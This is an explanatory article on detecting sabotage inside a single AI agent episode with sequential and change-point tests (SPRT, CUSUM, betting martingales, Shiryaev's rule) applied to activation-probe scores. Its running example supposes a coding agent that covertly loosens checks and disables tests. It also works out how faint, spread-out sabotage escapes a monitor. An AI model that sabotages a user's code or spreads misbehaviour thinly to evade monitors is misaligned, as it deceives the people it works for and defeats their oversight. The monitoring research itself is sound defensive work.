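# Sequential and change-point tests on a model's internal signals within a single agent episode

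## One misbehaving episode, many weak observations

A sequential test is a statistical procedure that checks after each new observation whether there is enough evidence to make a decision. A change-point test, which is closely related, looks for the moment when a stream of observations changed. Both come from industrial quality control. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that carry out long tasks with software tools. The tests use numbers that the model computes internally while it works. Researchers hope that misbehaviour leaves a trace in these numbers, and that a test can detect the trace by combining many observations, even if it is too faint to see in any one of them.

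### From a coding agent to a column of scores

A user asks a coding agent to move a company's billing code to a new library and leaves it to work alone for a few hours. That run, from the instruction to the end, is one episode, and its full record is the trajectory. In each step of the episode, the model writes some reasoning, makes a tool call, such as opening a file or running the tests, and receives the result. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments of about a word each. At 200 tokens a step, an episode of 400 steps has 80,000 tokens.

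At every token, each layer of the model produces an activation, a vector of often several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples to estimate whether some property, such as deception, is present. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. The resulting score is high when the activation resembles the training examples of deception. Since a step spans many tokens and an episode spans many steps, researchers also have to choose a pooling rule, a formula that combines many scores into one.

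Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set up agents of this kind at the research organisation FAR.AI. Every agent received an ordinary task, and some were also told to complete a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and filled in the answer, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The step's score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. A separate language model then read the transcripts and marked the onset, the first step that served the side task. Every step from the onset to the end of the episode counted as misbehaviour. Earlier steps counted as clean, as did every step of an honest episode.

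### The running example

Suppose the billing agent sabotages the code during 60 consecutive steps of a 400-step episode. It loosens some checks and disables some tests, and each edit could pass for tidying up. A probe gives every step one score. The scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 on clean steps and 0.3 on sabotaging steps. They are also independent from step to step, which real scores are not. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to compute exactly what each kind of test can achieve.

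A common measure of a detector's performance is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. In the running example, the score of a random sabotaging step minus that of a random clean step is normally distributed with mean 0.3 and variance 2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(0.3/√2), or about 0.58, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

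If an alarm tests each step separately with a threshold of 2.33, a clean step triggers it 1% of the time and a sabotaging step 2.1% of the time. But a clean episode has 400 steps, so 98% of clean episodes trigger at least one false alarm, which is too many for the alarm to be useful. Raising the threshold to 4.05 reduces this to 1% of clean episodes. A sabotaging step then crosses the threshold only about nine times in 100,000, and the chance that any of the episode's 60 sabotaging steps does so is roughly 0.5%.

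The example is deliberately weaker than the best published probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of agents with hidden side tasks. But a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because it averages over all thresholds, including many with more false positives than any operator would tolerate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure to deceive, a probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979. It detects 56.8% of the deceptive trajectories at a threshold that 2% of neutral turns exceed, but only 18.9% at a threshold that 1% exceed. These false-positive rates are per turn, so the chance of at least one false alarm is higher over a long episode.

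### Why other episodes do not help much

The usual remedy for a weak signal is to collect more cases. If an agent sabotaged one episode in five, an analyst could compare a few hundred of its episodes with a few hundred known to be clean and see a difference in average score, even if no single episode looked suspicious.

This fails when the agent misbehaves only once. Suppose a company runs 10,000 episodes like the one above and only one contains the sabotage. The 60 bad steps raise the average score over all four million steps by less than a hundredth of that average's standard deviation, so comparing fleets or months will not find them. Within the bad episode, the same 60 steps raise the average over 400 steps by 0.9 of its standard deviation, which is weak evidence but not negligible. The difference arises because the same evidence is mixed with noise from 400 steps instead of four million.

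Work on monitoring deployed language models often concerns changes across many interactions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes that statisticians analyze the whole trajectory of interactions rather than each prompt and response separately. Each completed interaction yields a score, a detection statistic combines the scores so far, and the alarm time is when that statistic first exceeds a limit. The question for deployment then becomes "Has the system's behavior changed?" A within-episode test uses the same procedure but scores the steps or tokens of a single run. Xie would also build such procedures on the observable record first and treat internal representations as an optional refinement, because they are specific to a model and outsiders often cannot access them. These concerns matter less for a developer monitoring its own model.

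Researchers still need other episodes to train the probe, and they need many clean ones to learn how scores behave when nothing is wrong.

### Concentrated and spread misbehaviour

An agent might spread its sabotage over sixty small acts, or it might do all its damage in a single action, such as sending a customer database to an outside address at step 212. Suppose that this one step has a mean score of 6 and the other 399 steps are clean. The table gives the chance of an alarm in each kind of bad episode under three pooling rules, with every threshold set so that 1% of clean episodes trigger an alarm.

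| Pooling rule | Spread: 60 steps with mean 0.3 | Concentrated: one step with mean 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 1.4% | 97% |
| Mean of all 400 scores | 8% | 2% |
| Mean of the 60 scores in a known window around the misbehaviour | 50% | 6% |

This pattern arises because, when a test sums n independent scores, a shift present in all of them grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only with √n. Summing sixty steps that are each shifted by 0.3 standard deviations therefore gives a shift of 0.3 × √60, or 2.3 standard deviations, and raises the AUROC from 0.58 for a single step to about 0.95. If only one score is shifted, the other 59 add only noise. Averaging over the whole episode gives an AUROC of 0.58 for the glaring action at step 212, the same as for a single sabotaging step in the running example.

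So pooling helps mainly when misbehaviour is spread over many steps, and it helps most when it covers those steps and few others. The 50% in the bottom row comes from a test that is given the 60 steps to examine in advance, information a real monitor lacks. No method of combining these scores can exceed 50% at the same false-alarm rate.

There is some evidence that an agent's misbehaviour can be spread over many steps. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied trajectories in which an attacker steers an agent towards goals such as data theft or log deletion while every step uses legitimate tools in an ordinary way. They tested nine step-level measures with three evaluator models. The best of the 27 combinations reached an AUROC of 73.49%, and one popular measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, stayed between 47% and 56%. None of these measures was an activation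 probe, and their own monitor uses only the agent's outward behaviour.

They then had a language model rate each trajectory on whether the agent was still within its role, still pursuing the user's goal and still relying on proper evidence. With these ratings, the AUROC rose above 97% using only the most deviant step in each trajectory, so the gain came from a better score rather than from pooling. Adding up scores can amplify even a slight difference between clean and sabotaging steps, but if a score has the same distribution on both, 400 scores are no more informative than one.

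### Did it happen, when did it start, how soon can we know?

Anyone who runs a monitor wants to know whether an episode contains misbehaviour and, if so, where it began, because an investigator has to decide which files to restore and which actions to undo. They also want to know early enough to intervene, which makes the problem quite different, because a live monitor has only the steps so far. An analyst with the finished trajectory can use steps from both before and after the onset, and can take as long as necessary. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), distinguishes on these grounds between offline methods, which locate a change in retrospect, and sequential methods, which try to detect it as it happens.

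A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm raised while the agent is still behaving properly, including one at step 50 of an episode whose sabotage starts at step 200. A miss is a bad episode that ends without an alarm. A correct alarm can also come late, and the detection delay is the number of tokens or steps between the onset of misbehavior and the alarm. In the running example, a delay of 20 steps would leave two thirds of the sabotage still to be carried out, while an alarm delayed by 70 steps would come after the sabotage had finished and could only help a later investigation.

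Lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated stream whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. This shift is a third the size of the one in the running example and is invisible in a plot of the raw data. With the threshold at 2, their running statistic raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. With the threshold at 1, it would detect the change sooner, but it also raises a false alarm at observation 112. This is one simulated run, so the 60-observation delay may not be typical.

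When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, usable evidence of it often appears before any visible consequences, so an early alarm would have something to detect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found that in 72% of them, the trajectory contained an observation or message contradicting the agent's error before any symptom appeared. In 32 of those 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already available when the fault entered. The agents acted on it in only seven. This evidence was plain text and the faults were unintentional, so the figures do not carry over to faint internal traces of sabotage.

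### Shewhart, Wald and Page

The choice between judging observations singly and adding them up is old. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the control chart, which compares each measurement separately with an upper and a lower limit, usually three standard deviations from the mean. A point outside the limits prompts an investigation. Even when nothing is wrong, normally distributed measurements cross a limit about once in 370 points, so a 400-step episode would produce about one false alarm on average. Xie and colleagues point out that the chart loses information because it ignores past observations, though it is also the best rule for catching a change the moment it occurs. Some agent monitors still judge each step separately. A detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measures how far each step's activation lies from the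 average over successful runs, and uses the largest distance as its internal signal for the whole episode.

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which keeps a running total of the evidence and makes a decision when the total crosses an upper or lower limit. The investigator chooses the acceptable risks of error beforehand. In 1954, E. S. Page adapted the idea to a process that starts out sound and goes wrong at an unknown time. His CUSUM test also keeps a running total, but resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, so that a long clean stretch cannot offset later evidence of trouble.

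## Theory of adding up log-likelihood ratios

Wald's test and Page's CUSUM both add up log-likelihood ratios. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is the natural logarithm of x's probability on a sabotaging step divided by its probability on a clean one. A score that is twice as probable under sabotage has a log-likelihood ratio of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A score that is equally probable in both cases has a log-likelihood ratio of 0, and a negative value favours clean behaviour.

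In the running example, sabotage raises the mean score from 0 to 0.3. When we divide one normal density by the other and take the logarithm, the squared terms in x cancel:

log-likelihood ratio = x²/2 − (x − 0.3)²/2 = 0.3x − 0.045

A score of 1 therefore adds 0.255 nats of evidence for sabotage, and a score of 0 subtracts 0.045. Even a score of 3, which one in 740 clean steps exceeds, is only 2.4 times as likely under sabotage as on a clean step.

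### Why the evidence adds

If the scores are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of each score. The likelihood ratio of the record is then the product of the ratios for each step, and its logarithm is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios for each step. For n steps of the running example, that sum is 0.3 times the total of the scores, minus 0.045n.

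Here the analyst could just as well add up the raw scores, but only because the two distributions are normal with equal spread. If sabotage instead left the mean at 0 and doubled the standard deviation, the log-likelihood ratio would be 0.375x² − 0.69. A score of −3 would then be strong evidence of sabotage, but the expected average score would be 0 with or without sabotage.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a fixed set of observations, the test that catches the most bad cases at a given false-alarm rate is the one that raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose a test may raise an alarm on 1% of clean episodes. Each record of scores that triggers an alarm adds its probability under clean behaviour to the false-alarm rate and its probability under sabotage to the detection rate. The test therefore catches the most sabotage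 if it raises alarms on the records with the highest ratio of sabotage probability to clean probability, which is the likelihood ratio, until the false-alarm rate reaches 1%. The lemma requires both distributions to be fully known.

The average log-likelihood ratio per step under sabotage is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.045, or 0.045 nats. This average is the KL divergence, which measures how fast evidence accumulates. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, it is half the square of the shift between their means, so halving the shift cuts the evidence per step to a quarter. A single step of obvious sabotage, with a mean score of 6, gives an average of 18 nats, as much as 400 steps of the faint sabotage.

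On a clean step, the log-likelihood ratio averages −0.045 nats. Its standard deviation is 0.3 nats whether or not the step is clean, nearly seven times the size of the average, so a single step provides little evidence.

### Choosing which steps to add

If the analyst knows which 60 steps to examine, the sum of their log-likelihood ratios averages 2.7 nats under sabotage and −2.7 otherwise, a gap of 2.3 standard deviations. A 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold almost exactly at the average under sabotage, so the alarm catches about half of sabotaged episodes. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test on the same 60 scores can catch more at that false-alarm rate.

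Adding up all 400 scores catches only about 8%. This is consistent with the lemma, because a sum with equal weights is the best test for sabotage on all 400 steps, and here 340 of them are clean. A clean step's score has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so its log-likelihood ratio is 0 and the correct test leaves it out.

The same calculation for other selections of steps shows how much the choice matters:

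| Steps in the sum | Shift in standard deviations | Bad episodes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 60 bad steps | 1.6 | 25% |
| All 60 bad steps | 2.3 | 50% |
| The 60 bad steps and 40 clean ones | 1.8 | 30% |
| The 60 bad steps and 140 clean ones | 1.3 | 15% |
| All 400 steps | 0.9 | 8% |

Leaving half of the sabotage out of the sum weakens the test as much as including 60 clean steps, so choosing which steps to sum matters as much as summing at all.

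### Wald's two limits

The tests above fix the number of steps in advance, but in the SPRT the number depends on the scores. The monitor declares sabotage when the running total of log-likelihood ratios reaches the upper limit, and declares the episode clean when the total falls to the lower limit.

*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) illustrates the test with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads either 55% or 45% of the time. Each head adds log(55/45) to the total and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the monitor only needs to track the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. If it stops when the difference reaches 23 in either direction, it picks the wrong bias just under 1% of the time and takes about 225 tosses on average.

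For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, Wald set the upper limit at log((1 − β)/α) and the lower limit at log(β/(1 − α)). *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short argument for these limits. Every record that ends with a likelihood ratio of at least B is at least B times as probable under sabotage as under clean behaviour. Summing over all such records shows that the chance of a correct alarm is at least B times the chance of a false one. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most (1 − β)/B, and a similar argument gives the lower limit.

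With a 1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the limits are 4.50 and −2.29 nats. Under sabotage, with the 0.3 shift present at every step, the total ends near the upper limit 90% of the time and near the lower one 10% of the time, which averages 3.82 nats. Each step adds 0.045 nats on average, so the test needs about 85 steps. On clean data, the final total averages −2.22 nats, and the test needs about 49 steps. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 145 steps in both cases.

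Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as good as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, on either clean or sabotaged episodes. A test therefore can't beat the SPRT's average on sabotaged episodes even if it takes more observations on clean ones. Wald had already argued that the SPRT was efficient, but, as *Testing randomness* (2019) points out, his argument ignored the possibility that the total jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

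The saving is an average, so an unlucky run can last much longer than 145 steps. The test is also optimal only for the two distributions the analyst specified. If the true shift is 0.15, halfway between them, the total doesn't tend to rise or fall, and the test takes about 115 steps on average. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the average can even exceed the length of a fixed test for shifts between the two hypotheses.

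### The least evidence a decision needs

The figure of 85 steps is also the minimum average under sabotage for any test with these error rates. In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, Balsubramani (2026) starts from the identity that the total KL divergence at stopping equals the expected number of observations times the divergence per observation. Reducing the record to a single verdict can lower this divergence but not raise it. A verdict of "sabotage" with probability 0.9 in bad episodes and 0.01 in clean ones has a divergence of 3.82 nats, and at 0.045 nats per step, reaching that total takes at least 85 steps on average.

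The billing agent's 60 sabotaging steps contain 2.7 nats in total, so no method of combining their scores can catch 90% of such episodes at a 1% false-alarm rate. A developer who wants that performance has to improve the probe. Raising the shift from 0.3 to 0.47 would be just enough for a fixed test on the 60 known steps.

Wald's limits are only approximate because the total usually jumps past a limit. In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) stress that these limits guarantee only that the two error rates add up to at most α + β, not that each rate stays within its own target. Limits of log(1/α) and log β guarantee both rates separately but make the test somewhat longer. In the running example the difference is small, since a typical step moves the total by about 0.3 nats and the upper limit is 4.5 nats away.

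The lower limit is a more serious problem for an agent monitor. A test that classifies the episode as clean after 49 steps and stops will miss sabotage that starts at step 200. The monitor can drop the lower limit and run until the episode ends, but its false-alarm guarantee must then cover every step at which it could raise an alarm.

### Betting against clean behaviour

Such a guarantee comes from treating the likelihood ratio as a bet. A gambler who suspects sabotage starts with 1 coin and stakes everything at each step. The payout multiplies the stake by the likelihood ratio of the next score. If f₀ is the density of clean scores and f₁ that of sabotaging ones, the average payout on clean data is

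∫ (f₁(x)/f₀(x)) f₀(x) dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1

The bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth after the next step equals their current wealth. A process with this property is a martingale. The wealth is the product of all the likelihood ratios so far, and its logarithm is the running total from Wald's test.

Jean Ville used such processes in 1939, according to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). By the inequality now named after him, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α on clean data is at most α. This is because a gambler who starts with 1 coin and plans to stop on reaching 100 still has an expected final wealth of at most 1, so at most one such gambler in a hundred can end up with 100. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series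 of fair bets is at most 50%.

A monitor that raises an alarm when the product of the likelihood ratios reaches 100 has a per-episode false-alarm rate of at most 1%, whether the episode lasts 40 steps or 40,000. This bound holds even if the analyst checks after every step and stops at any time. An ordinary 1% test repeated after every step would eventually raise a false alarm in every clean episode that went on long enough.

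An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value on clean data is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops, even if the scores determine when it stops. Ville's inequality applies to all e-processes, the simplest of which is the likelihood-ratio product.

This protection makes the alarm miss more sabotage. Reaching 100 requires a total of 4.61 nats, which takes about 102 sabotaging steps on average. If the gambler starts at the first of the 60 sabotaging steps and stops after the last, the alarm detects only about 26% of such episodes, compared with 50% for the fixed test on the same steps. These percentages, and those below for running tests, use a standard approximation that allows for jumps past the limit. The alarm's actual false-alarm rate within those 60 steps is about 0.2%, far below the permitted 1%.

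de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account exactly for the unused 0.8%. For a likelihood ratio with limit b and a horizon of N steps, they show that

1 = b × (false-alarm rate by step N) + overshoot + miss rate by step N

where the overshoot is the average excess over b at the moment of an alarm, counted as zero for runs without one. In the running example the three terms are about 0.22, 0.04 and 0.74. Most of the slack therefore exists because the test has had too little time, and an analyst who commits to a horizon can lower the limit to use it up. For 60 steps, a limit of about 37 keeps false alarms at 1% and raises detection to about 44%. The monitor may still stop early, but the guarantee lapses if it continues past the horizon.

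Fischer and Ramdas reduce the overshoot without fixing the number of steps in advance. They cap each step's likelihood ratio at the value that would bring the running product exactly to the alarm threshold, then increase the smaller ratios until the average under the null hypothesis is 1 again. The improved test never raises an alarm later than the original. With 60 steps of weak evidence, the improvement is small because the overshoot term is already small.

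### When a score depends on earlier ones

The argument uses independence only to compute the average payout of each bet on clean data. When scores are dependent, Ville's inequality still holds if each bet is fair given the earlier scores. To make the bets fair, the analyst has to replace f₁(x) and f₀(x) with the densities of the next score conditional on the earlier ones.

Suppose that consecutive clean scores have a correlation of 0.5 and that the last score was 2. The next clean score then has mean 1. The old formula ignores this correlation, so its likelihood ratio averages 1.33 instead of 1, and evidence can build up after high scores even when the agent does nothing wrong. With conditional densities, a next score of 1 adds −0.015 nats instead of 0.255, and the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1.

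The conditional version preserves the false-alarm guarantee. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that Wald's error bounds still hold when observations are dependent, but his formulas for the average number of steps do not. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) adds that, without conditional independence, a likelihood-ratio test with two thresholds is in general no longer optimal. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the probabilities of an agent's whole sequence of scores so far.

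The guarantee also requires the assumed clean distribution to be correct. If the billing agent's clean scores average 0.1 instead of 0, each step's likelihood ratio averages 1.03 instead of 1. Over 400 steps, this small error raises the false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 15%.

When the analyst knows the clean distribution only roughly, a safe bet must return no more than its stake on average under every distribution that could be the clean one. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a line of cells whose moves succeed with a probability somewhere between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that pays 1.1 times the stake for a successful move and 0.4 times the stake for a slip returns at most 0.995 times the stake on average for any probability in that range.

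In the running example, an analyst who knows only that the clean mean is 0.1 or less could compare a mean of 0.3 with a mean of 0.1. Each step's likelihood ratio then has an expected value of at most 1 for every permitted clean mean. But each sabotaging step adds 0.02 nats on average, less than half of what it added when the clean mean was known exactly, so the accumulated ratio takes about 230 steps to reach 100 instead of 102.

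### When the size of the effect is unknown

The analyst also has to choose f₁, the distribution of scores under sabotage, without knowing how much the next case will shift them. A wrong choice slows detection, but it does not cause false alarms, because the likelihood ratio averages 1 on clean data whatever f₁ is. If the analyst assumes a shift of 0.3 and the true shift is 0.15, the running total does not rise on average. Assuming 0.15 when the true shift is 0.3 still gains 0.034 of the available 0.045 nats per step, so it is safer to guess too low than too high.

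A gambler can split the starting coin among bets on several shift sizes, such as 0.1 and 0.3, instead of guessing one size. The winnings from each bet are reinvested only in that bet. Statisticians call the total wealth a mixture likelihood ratio. An average of fair bets is itself fair, so with the limit of 100, the chance of ever sounding a false alarm is still at most 1%.

If the gambler splits the money equally among bets on shifts of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 6, the total is always at least a fifth of what the best of these bets would have produced with all the money. Splitting therefore lowers the log of the total by at most log 5, or 1.6 nats, compared with the best bet. This loss is considerable for the faint sabotage, because the part bet on 0.3 may have to grow 500-fold before the total reaches 100, which takes about 138 sabotaging steps instead of 102. It hardly matters for a glaring first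 step with a score of 6, because the bet on a shift of 6 gains 18 nats at once. A gambler who had bet only on 0.3 would have gained 1.8 nats and raised no alarm.

A finer mixture covers more possible shifts but loses more evidence compared with a test that uses the true shift. If the weights follow a normal distribution over all shifts, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and every score equals its average under sabotage, the product reaches 100 after about 142 steps. The loss, measured on the log scale, grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of steps. The evidence grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the loss is a smaller share of it in a long run of sabotage than in a short one.

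The analyst may also estimate the shift from earlier scores and use that estimate in the next score's likelihood ratio. The test is not valid if the analyst picks the shift that best fits all the scores, including the latest, and uses it to compute the whole product of likelihood ratios, because the shift is then chosen after seeing the scores it is tested on. Even on clean data, that product will eventually cross any fixed limit.

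Kurečka and colleagues prove that their mixtures of bets gather evidence asymptotically at least as fast as any single fixed bet in the same family. In 925 tests across 23 environments, the mixtures detected mismatches between a model and its environment significantly sooner than existing monitors. The tests checked state transitions against formal models that specify the permitted probabilities, whereas a developer who monitors a language model's activations has to estimate the clean distribution from data. Both the mixture and the single bet start from the first step they are given, so neither accounts for a change that starts at an unknown later step.

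## Theory of detecting a change at an unknown step

Suppose the billing agent starts its sabotage at step 200. Each of the 199 clean steps before it lowers the running total of log-likelihood ratios by 0.045 nats on average, leaving the total at about −9 nats. The 60 sabotaging steps add only 2.7 nats, so the total stays below zero and does not reach an alarm threshold. Starting the total at step 200 would avoid this problem, but the step at which sabotage begins is not known in advance.

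### The best starting step

Page's CUSUM tries every starting step. After step n, it adds up the log-likelihood ratios from step k to step n for every possible k, and keeps the largest sum. If ℓᵢ is the log-likelihood ratio of step i, the statistic is

Wₙ = max(0, largest value of ℓₖ + … + ℓₙ over all k from 1 to n)

The 0 is the sum over no steps and covers the case where the sabotage has not started. Xie and colleagues point out that taking the maximum amounts to treating the most likely onset as the true one.

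At the end of a 400-step episode there are 400 such sums, but the monitor only has to store one number. When score n arrives, every sum that started earlier changes by the same amount, ℓₙ, so whichever was largest is still the largest. If Wₙ₋₁ was positive, the best sum is now Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ. If Wₙ₋₁ was 0, no earlier start had a positive sum, and the best choice is to start at step n itself, which gives 0 + ℓₙ. Either way,

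Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with W₀ = 0

The reset to zero follows from taking the maximum over possible onsets. When Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ is negative, every onset up to step n has more evidence against it than for it, so a sum that starts at step n + 1 will always be larger than one that started earlier.

The same statistic, W, is the plain running total minus its lowest value so far, counting the starting value of 0. On clean data the total drifts downwards and keeps setting new lows, so W stays near zero. After the onset the total drifts upwards, and W measures how far it has risen above its lowest value.

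### Ten scores by hand

The following made-up scores come from a better probe, whose average score rises by one standard deviation during sabotage. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is then x − 0.5. The agent behaves properly for four steps and starts sabotaging at step 5. The alarm threshold is 3 nats.

| Step | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | Plain total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
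| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −2.3 | 0 (last reset) |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 (alarm) |

At step 3 a high clean score raises the CUSUM to 0.6, and the next score brings it back to zero. At step 8 a low score reduces the CUSUM by 0.2 nats but does not reset it, because it was already above 0.2. The CUSUM triggers the alarm at step 10, five steps after the onset, when the plain total has only reached 0.9.

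The last reset is at step 5, so the estimated onset is step 6. This is one step late because the first sabotaging step, step 5, scored 0.2, which is more likely on a clean step. An investigator using this estimate would have to look slightly further back to find where the sabotage began.

### Run length and delay

A CUSUM runs until it raises an alarm, so on a long enough stretch of clean data it will eventually raise a false one. The average run length is the mean number of clean observations before a false alarm. With a shift of 1, a threshold of 3 nats gives an average run length of about 115 steps, so a real monitor would need a higher threshold.

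The average run length is the mean number of steps before a false alarm. According to Xie and colleagues, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed when the threshold is high, so in about 63% of clean runs the detector raises an alarm before the average run length. With an average run length of 10,000 steps, it raises an alarm in about 4% of clean 400-step episodes.

The betting argument from Wald's test gives a bound on the average run length. Each time the CUSUM resets, a new likelihood-ratio bet starts with one coin, and it ends in either another reset or an alarm. By Ville's inequality, a bet on clean data has at most an e^−h chance of ever reaching e^h coins, where h is the threshold in nats. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^h bets on average. Each bet lasts at least one step, so the average run length is at least e^h steps. For example, a threshold of log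 10,000, or 9.21 nats, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 steps.

Most bets last longer than one step, so the average run length is far above the guaranteed minimum. In the running example, a threshold of 9.21 nats gives an average run length of over 300,000 steps, and a threshold of about 5.8 nats is enough for 10,000 steps.

After the onset, the sum rises by the KL divergence at each step, so each extra nat of threshold delays detection of faint sabotage by about 1/0.045, or 22, steps. The same nat multiplies the average run length before a false alarm by about 2.7. Raising the threshold therefore increases the delay linearly and the average run length exponentially, but with only 60 steps of sabotage, a monitor can't add many nats before detection comes too late.

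### How soon an alarm can come

The delay also depends on when the sabotage starts and on the scores just before it. If the CUSUM stands at 2 nats at the onset, the alarm comes sooner than if it stands at zero. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging procedures by their worst-case delay, with both the onset and the earlier scores as unfavourable as possible. Moshe Pollak suggested a milder criterion in 1985, which takes the worst onset but averages over the earlier scores, given that no alarm has sounded before the onset. For the CUSUM both criteria give the same number, the average delay when the sum starts from zero.

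Lorden showed that, for large average run lengths, the worst-case delay of any procedure is at least about

log(average run length) / KL divergence

The numerator is roughly the evidence an alarm must require to keep false alarms that rare, and the denominator is the evidence each sabotaging step adds. Lorden also proved that the CUSUM attains this limit as the run length grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that his method was to treat a change detector as a collection of one-sided tests, one starting at every step, and derive its performance from theirs.

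George Moustakides improved the result in 1986 by proving that, for every average run length, no procedure has a smaller worst-case delay than the CUSUM. His theorem, like Wald and Wolfowitz's for the SPRT, assumes independent scores and exact knowledge of both distributions. Xie and colleagues report that, for dependent scores, the CUSUM with conditional log-likelihood ratios is still optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, under some regularity conditions.

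Lorden's formula is a first-order approximation and can be far off at run lengths an agent monitor would use. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) solves the equations for the delay numerically. The table compares its results with the formula at an average run length of 10,000 steps. The paper does not include a shift of 0.3, so that entry comes from David Siegmund's approximation, which closely matches the paper's other figures.

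| Shift in mean score | AUROC per step | KL divergence in nats | First-order delay in steps | Computed delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.045 | 205 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |

The formula overstates the delay because it charges the full 9.21 nats. For a shift of 0.5, the computed threshold is 6.56 nats.

By either calculation, the mean detection delay is much longer than the faint sabotage in the running example, which lasts 60 steps. If the CUSUM is at zero when the sabotage starts, it raises an alarm before the sabotage ends only about 15% of the time. Lowering the average run length to 1,000 steps would shorten the mean delay from 114 steps to about 65, but it would also cause false alarms in about 30% of clean episodes.

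To estimate how good the probe must be, we can set the first-order delay to 60 steps. This gives a shift of about 0.55, which corresponds to a single-step AUROC of 0.65. At that shift, the computed mean delay is about 41 steps, and about 85% of alarms come before the sabotage ends. A smaller shift of 0.44, with an AUROC of 0.62, gives a computed mean delay of 60 steps, but the sabotage then ends without an alarm in over 40% of episodes. These AUROCs are modest for a probe, but the calculation assumes that 60 scores in a row provide independent evidence.

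### Putting a probability on the onset

The CUSUM treats the onset as an unknown fixed number. In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev instead treated it as random, with the same small probability ρ of occurring at each step if it has not already occurred. The monitor can then compute the probability p that the sabotage has started, given the scores so far. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) derives the update for each new score. The probability first rises from p to p + (1 − p)ρ, because the sabotage may have started at this step. Bayes' rule then multiplies the resulting odds by the likelihood ratio of the new score.

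Suppose ρ is 0.01, sabotage shifts the scores by 1, and the first score is 2. Before the score arrives, the probability rises from 0 to 0.01. The score's likelihood ratio is e^1.5, or about 4.5, which raises the probability to about 0.043.

Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when p reaches a threshold. Among all rules that raise a false alarm with at most a given probability, it has the smallest average delay. To see why a threshold on p is enough, suppose that each step of delay carries a penalty of 1 and a false alarm carries a penalty of 100. The probability p contains all the information about the onset in the past scores. Raising an alarm now has an expected penalty of 100(1 − p), which falls linearly to zero as p rises to 1. The expected penalty for waiting also depends only on p, but it is concave in p and still positive at p = 1. The two curves therefore cross only once, and above the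 crossing, raising the alarm has the lower expected penalty.

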